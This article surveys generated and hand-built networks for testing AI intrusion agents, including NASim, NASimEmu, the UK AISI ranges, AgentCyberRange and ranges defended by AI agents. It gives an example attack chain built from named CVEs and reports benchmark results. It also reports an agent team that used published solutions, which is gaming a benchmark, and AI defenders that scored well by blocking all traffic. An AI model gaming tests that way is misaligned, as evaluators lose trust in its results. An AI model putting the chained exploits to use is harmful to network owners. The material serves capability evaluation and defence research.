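# Procedurally generated network topologies for testing AI intrusion agents

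## What it means to generate a network for an intrusion test

In security testing, a procedurally generated network is a computer network that a program designs from parameters, rules and random choices. Researchers use such networks to train and test AI intrusion agents, which are programs that try to break into a network and then move from machine to machine. Some agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error which attack to try next (reinforcement learning). Others are large language models with access to a command line and standard hacking tools. The older method is to have security specialists design each test network by hand, which scales poorly when researchers need a thousand of them.

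An intrusion test automates a penetration test, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* as an authorised simulated attack on a computer system. The agent starts outside the network, or on one machine inside it, and knows little or nothing about the rest. It has to find machines, break into one, often gain more rights there, and use that machine to reach others it couldn't reach before, until it obtains its target, such as a file of customer records. Peng and colleagues note that the agent must also keep track of its rights and passwords on several machines at once, and use each success to carry out the next attack.

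### A network of four subnets

A host is a machine on a network, and a service is a program on a host that accepts connections from other machines, such as a website or a database. A subnet is a group of hosts that can all communicate freely with one another. Firewalls between subnets have rules that specify which services' traffic may pass from one subnet to another. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz and Kurniawati, 2019) describes a Network Attack Simulator, later called NASim, built from much the same components.

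| Subnet | Hosts | Services | Traffic the firewall lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMZ | one web server (Windows) | WordPress website | web traffic from the internet |
| Service | one file server (Linux) | ProFTPD file transfer | file transfer from the DMZ and the user subnet |
| User | three office workstations | remote login | remote login from the service subnet |
| Database | one records server (Linux) | MySQL database, PhpWiki wiki | database and web traffic from the service subnet |

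A demilitarised zone (DMZ) is a perimeter segment between the internal and external networks, according to *demilitarized zone (DMZ)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. It holds the machines that outsiders need to reach, and the firewall blocks their access to everything else.

Breaking in requires a vulnerability, a flaw in some piece of software, and an exploit, a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Publicly known flaws carry a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as an alphanumeric identifier for one specific vulnerability. Suppose that four programs in the company are badly out of date. The flaws below are real, and Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, use all of them on virtual machines. An agent could then proceed as follows:

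1. From the internet, it exploits CVE-2016-1209 in WordPress and gains an ordinary user's rights on the web server.
2. From the web server, it finds the file server and exploits CVE-2015-3306 in ProFTPD.
3. From the file server, it reaches the wiki on the records server and exploits CVE-2014-5519. It again has only an ordinary user's rights, and an ordinary user cannot open the customer records.
4. On the records server itself, it exploits CVE-2015-1328 in the Linux kernel, becomes administrator and reads the records.

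Moving from the web server to the file server and then to the records server is lateral movement. MITRE, the American research organisation that publishes the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, uses that term for the ways an intruder enters and controls remote systems on a network. Becoming administrator on a machine the agent already controls is privilege escalation, which MITRE describes as an attempt "to gain higher-level permissions".

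The whole sequence is an attack path. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) describes such a path as a series of exploits that leads to an undesirable state, such as the intruder having administrative access to a critical host. The three workstations are not on any attack path here, but the agent cannot know this and may spend much effort on them.

### What a generator can vary

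A generator is a program that produces many networks of this kind, each called an instance. The seed is the number that starts the generator's random choices, so the same seed gives the same instance. Generators seldom randomize the whole description of a network, and the part that stays fixed is called the template.

The most obvious thing to vary is the topology, meaning which parts of the network can reach which others. In the company above, each of the four subnets is either open or closed to the internet and to each of the other three. That makes sixteen yes-or-no choices and 65,536 possible topologies, not counting the choice of which services the firewall lets through. Even one new rule can change the agent's path. If the rule lets web traffic pass from the DMZ to the database subnet, the agent no longer has to go through the file server, which saves it a hop.

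Host configuration, meaning the operating system and services on each machine, is a separate layer. Vulnerabilities are another, because two networks can run the same programs and differ only in which ones are patched. A generator can also move the goal. If the customer records are on a workstation, the attacker needs a different path through the same topology and a flaw on that workstation. The company above has no such flaw. Finally, a generator can add background machines. Using three hundred workstations instead of three makes the search longer but doesn't change the attack path.

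Each layer tends to have its own settings. With the sample settings in C-CyberBattleSim's *Scenario Generation*, the generator draws 10 to 100 machines and one to three services, with separate probabilities of up to 0.33 for incoming and outgoing firewall rules. The generator in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) samples the number of subnets, the number of hosts on each, and the hosts where the agents start.

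A test that varies one of these layers does not necessarily vary the others, and the number of instances doesn't show which layers varied. A thousand copies of the company that differ only in their number of workstations all have the same attack path. A benchmark can make this clear by reporting the number of distinct attack paths alongside the number of networks. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) does this, listing 1,148 networks and 287 distinct attack chains.

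Varying a single layer can still be the right choice. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) change only the addresses of hosts and subnets and keep the rest of an enterprise network fixed. They object that earlier work often changed size, goals and other features together, so nobody could tell which change had caused an agent to fail. Varying more layers tests an agent on a wider range of networks but makes its failures harder to diagnose, so test designers have to choose one approach or include some of each.

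### Networks without a solution

Random choices also produce broken networks. If a program tosses a coin for each of the sixteen connections in the example, one topology in sixteen has no way in from the internet. Many others let the agent in but trap it in a subnet from which it can reach nothing vulnerable. A network is solvable if at least one attack path to the goal exists and works. An agent's failure on an unsolvable network is uninformative, because a perfect attacker would have failed too.

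One remedy is to constrain the random choices. According to NASim's *Scenario Generation Explanation*, the generator always allows traffic for at least one service running on each subnet, even if that leaves the firewall more open than the user requested. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) reports that the same generator also ensures that every subnet contains at least one vulnerable host and that every host holding a goal has a flaw that leads to full administrator rights.

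Janisch and colleagues do not guarantee that their generated networks have a solution, because real networks come with no such guarantee. This is reasonable for training, since an agent should learn when to give up, but whoever scores the agent still needs to know which networks could be solved.

### One exploit in a simulator and on real machines

So far the company is only a description. A simulator keeps the network as data and uses rules to compute the result of each attack step. An emulated range is a test network of running virtual machines or containers (lighter, isolated environments that share one operating system), on which real commands and exploits have to work. *NASimEmu* offers both through a single interface, so we can follow the attack on the WordPress server in each.

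In the simulator, the web server is a short record containing an address, an operating system, a list of services and a flag for whether the agent has compromised it. The exploit is also a short record. For example, NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* gives an exploit against the remote-login service SSH a cost of 2, a success probability of 0.6 and user-level access as its result. When the agent chooses to exploit WordPress, the program applies a rule like the one Schwartz and Kurniawati set out. It checks that the agent can reach the host, that the host runs the service and that the firewall allows the traffic, and then compares a random number with the success probability. If the checks and the draw succeed, the program sets the flag to true. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), which introduced the simulator CyberBattleSim, states that "no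 security exploit actually takes place in it".

On virtual machines, the *NASimEmu* software carries out the agent's same choice for real. It translates the choice into a command for Metasploit, a standard collection of ready-made exploits, and fills in the server's address, the port, the folder that holds WordPress and the page with the vulnerable form. Metasploit uploads a file through that form and opens a session on the server. The software then lists the top folder of the disk to check for the sensitive file, and runs a Windows command that reports the current account's rights. It uses these results to fill in the same few fields that the simulator would have changed directly.

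An agent that succeeds in a simulator may fail on a real network. Janisch and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator assumes an exploit can work wherever the right service is running, whereas a real service may have a patch or an unusual configuration. Simulated and real networks also test different skills. Some of the agents that Ondřej and colleagues compare are language models, which act in the simulator by choosing from five types of action, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service. This tests whether a model can plan, but not whether it can get a difficult exploit to run.

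In return, the simulator is fast. On one core of a laptop, Schwartz and Kurniawati measured between about 17,000 and 126,000 actions per second, depending on the size of the network. Between two virtual machines, scanning a single port took a quarter of a second and an exploit took three to five seconds. Those figures are from 2019, but the gap is far too wide for newer hardware to close. A new simulated network also takes very little time to create, since it is only another set of records. One with 10 machines and 10 services loaded in under a thousandth of a second. According to Microsoft, another advantage is that an agent trained in such an abstract simulation is of no direct use against real systems.

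An emulated range needs memory and disk space for every machine, software versions that still install, and working routes between subnets. It usually also needs people to design, set up and maintain it. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and Buhaiu (2026) thank three colleagues for setting up and maintaining the network in Crate, a Swedish cyber range, and two people at another agency for the original scenario and its topology.

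Solvability is harder to ensure on running machines, because exploits that work separately may not work in sequence. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a flaw that only lets the attacker read files, followed by an exploit that needs to run commands. Even when two exploits are compatible in principle, a firewall may block the connection that the second has to make back to the attacker. The reliable check is end-to-end validation, which means carrying out the whole attack on the deployed instance to see whether it reaches the goal. Jiang and colleagues' automated system took 16.2 minutes on average to set up one network and complete the first such check, so processing a thousand networks one after another would take about eleven days.

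### Three questions about generated networks

The value of a score on generated networks depends partly on whether they resemble real enterprise networks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between a test environment and reality into two parts, the virtualisation of the environment and the modelling of the task, and gives simulated users and attackers a large role. Using real machines is therefore not enough to make a network realistic. The company above could run real Windows and Linux and still have no users logging in and subnets that no administrator would arrange that way.

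Generation may also help protect a test against leaked answers and overfitting. Contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, mainly concerns language models because they learn from much of the public internet. Peng and colleagues note that it makes it hard for an evaluator to tell whether a model worked out an attack or remembered it. A newly generated network has no published solution, but its vulnerabilities may have been public for years, so a model could still remember how to exploit them.

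Overfitting is learning the particular test instead of the skill. Microsoft's article describes a toy network that takes about 20 actions to take over with the best strategy and about 50 for a person on a first attempt. Because the network never changes, a person who replays it soon remembers the right sequence, and a learning agent can do the same. Random instances prevent this, but an agent can still overfit to the generator by learning regularities that hold in its networks but not in real ones. The guarantees of solvability create such regularities. If every subnet contains a vulnerable host, an agent can learn that persistence always works. Researchers usually test on held-out networks, which they keep out of training and tuning, but if those networks come from the same generator, they have the same regularities.

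The remaining question is whether a program can turn a generated network into running machines without human work. A simulator can run the network description directly. On an emulated range, a person or program has to install the software, connect the subnets, find exploits that work in sequence, and carry out the attack to confirm that the path works. If a specialist has to repair each instance by hand, the generator has automated only the network's design.

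## The hand-built ranges now used to test frontier models

In the best-known tests of frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day), specialists design a network without a generator, build it from running machines, and have each model attack the same network. The designers also have to make sure the attack works on those machines.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, uses ranges that imitate company networks. AISI describes them as expert-built, with vulnerabilities arranged in a chain that starts once the attacker has access to the network. In May 2026 it had two. The Last Ones has about 20 hosts in four subnets, and its designers divided the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The other, Cooling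 Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, compares nine models on The Last Ones. Three models had ten runs each with a budget of 100 million tokens. Four had five runs each at that budget and ten or fifteen at 10 million tokens, and the two oldest had ten runs each at 10 million only. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower, but AISI warns against reading much into that because the model got stuck in the office part of the network, not the industrial part.

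A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Further training of a model AISI had already tested was enough to solve Cooling Tower, which was unsolved in AISI's earlier report.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a real company, as AISI noted. Nobody defended them, and models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded in April that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the strongest models, and then built a harder series in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is a threat-modelled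 network, meaning that its builders worked out the likely attacks in advance, and its security design was reviewed. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, adds that the range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and that experts spent five months building it.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*). The fastest run took five hours and 18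 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer" (quoted in Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the designers had planned. The network was well secured but had no active defenders. Even so, the newest models beat the range the first time AISI tested them on it, although it had taken five months of expert work to build.

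### AgentCyberRange

AISI keeps The Last Ones private. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University set out to build an open counterpart, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, and published the setups for others to run. The benchmark has one part on attacking web applications and another on moving through internal networks. The internal-network part, which is the relevant one here, has eight ranges with 156 internal hosts. Six security experts, each with more than five years of experience, helped build the benchmark.

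Each range has 15 to 23 hosts in three to seven subnets. Across all the ranges, 43 of the 156 hosts lie on an attack chain, three to six per range, and the other 113 are decoys. The designers restricted which hosts can reach which others, so that an agent has to work its way inwards instead of scanning everything from the start. They included systems that a modern company runs, such as wikis, code repositories and AI applications. Some ranges also hinder the agent slightly with anti-virus software, machines that restart periodically, or a simulated defender that reacts to noisy behaviour.

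Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, each a model paired with software that lets it run commands. In the hardest setting the agent received only the address of its entry point. It had 500 steps and two hours per task. A program scored each run by checking each host for a marker file that the agent could leave only after breaking in.

| Model | Single attempt | Average of three attempts | Solved in at least one of three |
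|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead, and its score rose to 46.3% when the researchers gave it more concrete hints. The order of the rest is much less certain. Qwen scores well above Claude Opus 4.7 on a single attempt but slightly below it on the three-run average. The Claude figures also leave out 12 runs in which the model refused to attack for safety reasons. The single-attempt scores in the table are all multiples of 1/41, so there seem to be only 41 scored targets, and one more success adds 2.4 percentage points.

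Results also varied widely between ranges, which the averages don't show. The best agents took over nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. Much of the failure came from agents spending many steps on decoy hosts that had no weakness to find, where an experienced tester would have moved on.

The 31.7% figure understates what AI systems could do at the end of 2026. GPT-5.5 had already finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs in May, and the models that beat Zero Energy are newer and far stronger. The time limit probably lowered the score too. GLM-5.1 used an average of 111 of its 120 minutes, and AISI found that models kept making progress on its ranges up to a budget of 100 million tokens.

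### What designers gain and what they pay

A human designer can give each machine a reason to be there. In one of the Fudan ranges, the intended path leads through a company wiki that holds the credentials for the code repository, which holds the source code of the application the attacker needs next. The agents broke into the wiki but failed to search it properly. The range exposed this failure because its three systems fit together the way they might in a real company. A generator that draws hosts and flaws at random would rarely produce such a chain unless someone had written it into the template.

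The designer usually also knows the solution, so the range is known to be solvable and testers can give partial credit. AISI could report that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps of The Last Ones, which is more informative than reporting only that it never finished. Zero Energy was built without a planted route to make it more realistic, so nobody could be sure that a route existed until a model found one. Until then, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have meant either that the model was a weak attacker or that the network was impossible to solve.

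Keeping the network fixed makes results comparable over time, since every model from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview faced the same 32 steps. A generated network can also be kept fixed, because the generator can reproduce it from its seed.

Building these ranges by hand takes so much labour that few exist. Jiang and colleagues complain that multi-host benchmarks in general depend on a small collection of fixed scenarios. AISI had only two ranges, so it left them out when it estimated how fast cyber capability was growing and used its larger set of short, self-contained tasks instead. Testing on few networks also leaves a large statistical error, however many times each model runs on them.

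Solutions to a fixed range can also become public. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Dante, a 15-machine practice network from the training company Hack The Box. The agent has to collect flags, which are hidden pieces of text that prove it got in. One team of agents collected 19 of the 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions along the way, and the researchers could verify only 14 as its own work. AISI limits this risk by keeping its range, The Last Ones, private, but this means outsiders cannot rerun the test. Liu and colleagues instead made their range public.

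Hand-built ranges also saturate, meaning they become too easy to tell good models apart. When one model succeeds in 11 of 11 completed runs and another in 12 of 12, their success rates don't show which is better. The evaluator can still compare time and cost, and a solved range remains useful for testing weaker models. AISI has used The Last Ones to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the frontier. But AISI needs a new range to follow the frontier itself, and five months is a long time to build one when Cooling Tower was solved about a month after AISI had reported that Mythos Preview could not finish it.

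### Adding defenders to existing ranges

Designers can make an old range harder by adding a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues leave the network as it is and place a second AI agent in it, which can change passwords, add firewall rules, stop suspicious processes and cut off machines during the attack. They argue that this keeps a test from saturating, because attackers and defenders both improve as the underlying models do.

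The researchers ran their tests on four networks. Two are hand-designed and come from MHBench, an open test platform, and the other two are commercial exercises from the company CYBER RANGES, where three of the co-authors work. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either Claude Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, and had administrative access to the machines it protected. On MHBench, the researchers also varied how many hosts the defender could access, from a single host to every host on the network.

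| Network | Defender | Attacker's result without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts | on one host | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| MHBench, 6 hosts | covering all hosts | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | on one host | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | covering all hosts | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Commercial, enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 hosts | 6 of 13 |
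| Commercial, enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 hosts | 11 of 13 |
| Commercial, military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 hosts | 0 |
| Commercial, military | alias2-mini | 16 hosts | 0 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of attacker success to 0–55%. The 55% appears to be the six hosts the attacker took in the defended enterprise exercise, divided by the eleven it took with no defender. The range covers only the better defences. With a defender on only one host, the attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags. In the enterprise exercise, alias2-mini made no difference as a defender and eventually locked itself out of its own machine.

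Some of the zeros are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-host network, the defenders that covered every host set the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A real company could not operate that way. The experiment measured success only by flags and compromised hosts, so defenders were not penalized for shutting the services down.

In the military exercise, the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 hosts, whereas one defended run ended after seven hours and the other after less than five, when the attacker had stalled. In an undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took only three hosts. It took none against alias2-mini, but the researchers attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in the range. The enterprise exercise probably provides the firmest evidence that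 a defender matters. Claude Opus 4.6 as defender roughly tripled the time the attacker needed, from about four hours to twelve, although the attacker still won. Each defender played each commercial exercise only once, so even this result is a single comparison.

In a dynamic range, passwords, settings and permitted traffic change during the attack. The changes differ from run to run, and neither the attacker nor the experimenter can predict them, so an attacker that had memorised the original solution could find some of its steps blocked. Because the defender mostly closes connections and rarely opens new ones, the attacker is left with part of the original attack paths, or none of them. The hosts, the subnets and the location of the goal stay as the designers left them. An agent that has learned the layout of one of these networks can still use that knowledge, and testing it on the same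 six hosts with a hundred different defenders still covers only one company's network.

Adding a defender also gives up two advantages of hand design. Evaluators no longer know whether the network is still solvable once the defender has acted, and the attacker's score now depends on the defending model. If they upgrade the defender along with the attacker, the test stays difficult, but they can't tell from the scores how much the attacker has improved. Using the same defender every year would make the scores comparable again, until attackers learn to beat it.

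## NASim and NASimEmu: random networks in simulation and on virtual machines

Generators of random networks are older than the ranges AISI uses to test frontier models. Jonathon Schwartz wrote the first version of NASim for an honours thesis in 2018, when researchers had no free, lightweight simulator in which a learning agent could practise attacking a network. Schwartz and Kurniawati also wanted a standard network that could grow to any size, so researchers could compare agents on it. NASim can therefore generate a network from only the number of machines and the number of services. NASimEmu followed in 2023, with more variation between networks and a way to run them on virtual machines.

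Both systems are now outdated, and their agents were far weaker than the language models that complete AISI's ranges today. But the generators are simple enough to follow rule by rule, and it is easy to see which parts of a network they randomize.

### One layout at every size

Schwartz and Kurniawati took NASim's layout from Sarraute and colleagues, who had used it to test attack-planning software. Speicher and colleagues had already built a generator around the same layout in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017). They used it to test how large a network their defence-planning program could handle, and the program solved more than half of the test networks at sizes of up to 800 hosts. Such a test requires networks of many sizes, but their shapes don't have to differ much.

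The layout has four zones. The internet contains only the attacker's machine and connects only to the DMZ. The DMZ and the sensitive zone are one subnet each. The user zone is a tree of subnets, each with at most five machines and at most two subnets directly below it. The DMZ, the sensitive subnet and the top user subnet all connect to one another. In NASim only the top user subnet connects to the sensitive subnet, whereas in Speicher and colleagues' version every user subnet does. The attacker's two goals are a machine in the sensitive subnet and a machine in a user subnet at the end of a branch.

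The allocation rule, as Simon, Libin and Mees describe it in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, puts one of every 40 hosts in the DMZ and one in the sensitive subnet. The rest go to the user zone. A network of 40 hosts therefore has 38 user machines, enough for seven full subnets and an eighth with three machines. If the generator fills the tree from the top, the result is this:

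| Part of the network | Subnets | Hosts | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMZ | 1 | 1 | internet, sensitive subnet, top user subnet |
| Sensitive | 1 | 1 | DMZ, top user subnet |
| User, level 1 | 1 | 5 | DMZ, sensitive subnet, both level 2 subnets |
| User, level 2 | 2 | 10 | level 1, two level 3 subnets each |
| User, level 3 | 4 | 20 | level 2; one also connects to level 4 |
| User, level 4 | 1 | 3 | one level 3 subnet |

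To reach the user goal, the agent has to break into the DMZ machine and then one machine at each level on the way down. That makes four or five machines in all, depending on which branch holds the goal. (For larger networks the descriptions differ. Schwartz's thesis keeps a single machine in the DMZ and another in the sensitive subnet however large the network becomes, while Simon and colleagues' rule adds one to each for every further 40 hosts.)

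Whatever the seed, every 40-host network from this generator has the same ten subnets and the same eleven links between them, counting the link to the internet. Network Attack Simulator's *Scenario Generator*, a page of the software's documentation, lists every setting a user can choose. These include the number of hosts, services and operating systems, the cost of each kind of action and the rewards, but not the number of subnets, the shape of the tree or the links between zones. The user goal also stays in the same place unless the user turns on an option that moves it. NASim therefore has only one pattern of links for each number of hosts, whereas the four-subnet company in the opening example had 65,536 possible patterns of open and closed connections.

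### Host configurations that repeat

The machines themselves are generated much more randomly. Companies tend to standardise their computers, so most workstations run the same software and have the same flaws. Choosing each machine's software independently would not reproduce this similarity, so Speicher and colleagues used a nested Dirichlet process, a random drawing method in which earlier results become more likely to recur. Schwartz and Kurniawati adopted it.

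The generator configures hosts one at a time. For host number *i*, it makes a fresh configuration with probability

α_H / (α_H + *i* − 1)

and otherwise copies a host picked at random from those it has already configured. The setting α_H controls how varied the network is. At NASim's default of 2, the first host always gets a fresh configuration. The second does so with probability 2/3, the tenth with probability 2/11 and the fortieth with probability 2/41, or about 5%. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of 6.6 fresh configurations in a network of 40 hosts. If α_H were 20, the average would be about 22.

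The process is nested because the contents of each new configuration come from a second draw of the same kind. Speicher and colleagues first draw the number of vulnerabilities from a Poisson distribution with mean λ_V. Each vulnerability is either a new one from a public database or a repeat of one drawn earlier, and the parameter α_V controls how often repeats occur. NASim applies the idea to services. In Schwartz's version, services can have arbitrary names, and the attacker has one matching exploit for each.

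With a low α_H and a high α_V, the network has a few standard machine types that share little software. An exploit that works on one workstation therefore probably works on many other workstations, but on few machines of any other type. With a high α_H and a low α_V, most machines differ, but many of them run the same few services.

Copying configurations from earlier hosts is one of the more realistic parts of NASim, though only roughly so. Speicher and colleagues justify the method by noting that workstations resemble each other, as do machines in a cluster. But the formula ignores the role of the host it copies from, so a workstation is as likely to copy the DMZ server as it is to copy any particular workstation. NASim's documentation also describes the default settings only as producing "fairly correlated configurations" and does not tie them to measurements of any company.

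### Firewalls and the guaranteed route

NASim puts no firewall between user subnets. The generator randomly chooses which services may pass between zones. A setting called restrictiveness caps the number of permitted services at five by default, so a network with five or fewer services may have none blocked. Every exploit always succeeds by default. Users can instead choose a mixture of exploits that succeed 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. NASim's developers based these proportions on how difficult the ten most common vulnerabilities of 2017 were to exploit.

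The generator constrains these random choices to keep networks solvable. According to Schwartz's thesis, an agent in any subnet can exploit at least one service on at least one machine in each connected subnet. The agent can therefore gain a foothold in every subnet and never has to recognize a dead end and turn back.

The sensitive goal is also very close to the attacker, and only the user goal requires much searching. In a 40-host network, the sensitive machine is the only one in its subnet, so the agent must be able to exploit it directly from the DMZ. An agent trained on a million such networks could learn to attack the DMZ machine and then the sensitive machine, which would work for every seed.

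Schwartz and Kurniawati trained and tested each agent in the first NASim experiments on a single network, so they did not test for this kind of habit. The agents also knew the topology from the start. They found the best attack paths in several small networks but could not handle large ones, because the number of situations an agent may face grows exponentially with network size. For each exploitable service on each machine, the agent may know that the service is present, know that it is absent, or not know. With 40 machines and five services, this alone gives 3^200 combinations, a number with 96 digits.

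Training on a single network remained common for years. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that even researchers who moved to more realistic environments often trained agents in fixed scenarios, so they had to retrain the agents after a slight change in the network.

### Dynamic scenarios in NASimEmu

Janisch and colleagues built NASimEmu because they objected to researchers measuring success by how many training steps an agent needed to learn the best path through one network. A real attacker knows little about a network's layout or where its valuable files are, so they argued that the useful measure is how well an agent performs on networks it hasn't seen before.

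NASimEmu accepts three kinds of scenario. In a static scenario, the author specifies every subnet and host. NASim's generator produces random scenarios. Janisch and colleagues added dynamic scenarios, in which the author describes a typical network, such as that of a university or a company. The topology and the lists of possible services and exploits stay fixed, but the number of hosts in each subnet and the configuration of each host can vary randomly. For each subnet, the author also sets the probability that a host holds sensitive data.

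| | NASim's random scenarios | NASimEmu's dynamic scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Subnets and links | follow from the number of hosts | drawn by the author |
| Hosts per subnet | follow from the number of hosts | random within limits |
| Host configurations | random and correlated | random and independent |
| Traffic between connected subnets | random choice of services between zones | everything passes |
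| Location of goals | fixed by default | random, by subnet |
| Solution | guaranteed | not guaranteed |

The pattern of links isn't random in either column. To expose agents to several topologies in NASimEmu, someone has to draw them, and the simulator then picks one for each attack.

The simulator also shuffles the numbers that identify subnets and hosts at the start of every attack. Without shuffling, an agent could learn that the data is usually on the first host of the third subnet and ignore everything else. Janisch and colleagues also limited the agent's input to the hosts it has discovered, so the size of the input no longer reveals the size of the network. The simulated attack continues after the agent has compromised the last sensitive host, because an intruder in a real network gets no signal that none remain. The agent therefore has to decide for itself when to stop. The agents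 in their experiments could not make that decision, so the researchers ended each attack after 20 steps.

### Transfer between small and medium networks

Janisch and colleagues tested transfer with four hand-drawn topologies, each in a small and a medium version. The simplest has a DMZ with a user subnet behind it and no sensitive data, so an agent does best by giving up early. The next adds a service subnet with sensitive hosts. Another adds a database subnet that the agent can discover only after breaking into the user subnet. The last is a variation in which the attacker starts in the user subnet instead of the DMZ. Apart from a subnet with a single host, subnets have one to three or two to five hosts in the small versions and four to six or six to ten in the medium versions.

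In one experiment, agents trained on small versions of the two simpler topologies and then attacked medium versions of the two with a database subnet. The other experiment went from medium to small. The researchers compared two designs of neural network, which both learned by the same method:

- The fixed-input model takes a list with places for 30 hosts and fills the unused places with zeros. It has separate weights for each place, so whatever it learns about the third host on the list does not carry over to the twelfth. It has 77,294 parameters.
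- The size-invariant model applies the same small function to every host and combines the results into a summary of the network, which it uses when it scores the possible actions on each host. It can handle any number of hosts and has only 4,684 parameters.

The two models performed about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on. On new kinds, the size-invariant model earned more reward per step in both experiments, averaged over six runs. The paper's most useful result is probably that the old practice of testing agents on their training network would not have revealed the fixed-input model's weakness.

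The experiments don't show why the fixed-input model did worse, because size and topology changed together. Testing on medium versions of the training topologies would have separated the two. Janisch and colleagues ran the medium-to-small experiment because small training networks leave most of the 30 places empty and the weights for those places poorly trained. The new topologies were also not very different from the training ones. The one with a DMZ entry is a training topology with one more subnet, and all four use the same services.

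The training needed a fast simulator. A run of 200 rounds, or about 41 million steps, took around 20 hours on two processor cores. The same number of steps would take about four months if each took a quarter of a second, the time Schwartz and Kurniawati measured for scanning one port on a virtual machine. It would take nearly four years at three seconds per step, their lower figure for an exploit.

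### From a scenario file to virtual machines

One command converts a generated NASimEmu scenario into a file for Vagrant, a program that creates and manages virtual machines. A second command starts the machines. A virtual router divides them into subnets, and another machine launches the agent's attacks with Metasploit. As the agent breaks into hosts, the software routes its later attacks through them.

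Nobody has to repair each NASimEmu network by hand, largely because the generator chooses from only six services: ProFTPD, Drupal, PhpWiki, WordPress, ElasticSearch and MySQL. The target machines come from ready-made Windows and Linux images, and the scenario file determines which services to switch on. All the services but MySQL have a working exploit, and the Linux machines also have a kernel flaw that gives administrator rights. To add another service, a person must write scripts to install, start and detect it. To make it exploitable, they must also find a Metasploit module for it and write code to translate the agent's choice into a command and the output back into the agent's input. Doing this work once per service instead of once per network is worthwhile if the selection of services is large enough to be interesting, but six is too few.

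Even this short list can produce goals that no agent can reach. The WordPress exploit works on Windows but gives only an ordinary user's rights, and NASimEmu has no way to gain further rights on Windows. If a sensitive Windows host runs WordPress but not ElasticSearch, an agent can break in and see the file but cannot open it.

Janisch and colleagues tried the emulator with one trained agent on one network of 10 virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's machine, all on an ordinary personal computer. They call the experiment qualitative. The agent broke into the DMZ machine through WordPress and discovered four more hosts. It took over one of them through ProFTPD, found nothing of value there, and moved to a host in the other subnet. It broke into that host through Drupal, used the kernel flaw to become administrator, and recovered the sensitive file at step 17.

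The log shows a less capable agent than that outline suggests. Seven of the steps were scans for local processes, which do nothing in this version of NASimEmu. Two exploits failed for no obvious reason, then worked when the agent retried them. The agent had no memory, and a failed action left its input unchanged, so it was likely to choose the same action again. Retrying helps when a connection drops briefly, but against a patched service the agent could repeat the same failed exploit for the rest of the attack.

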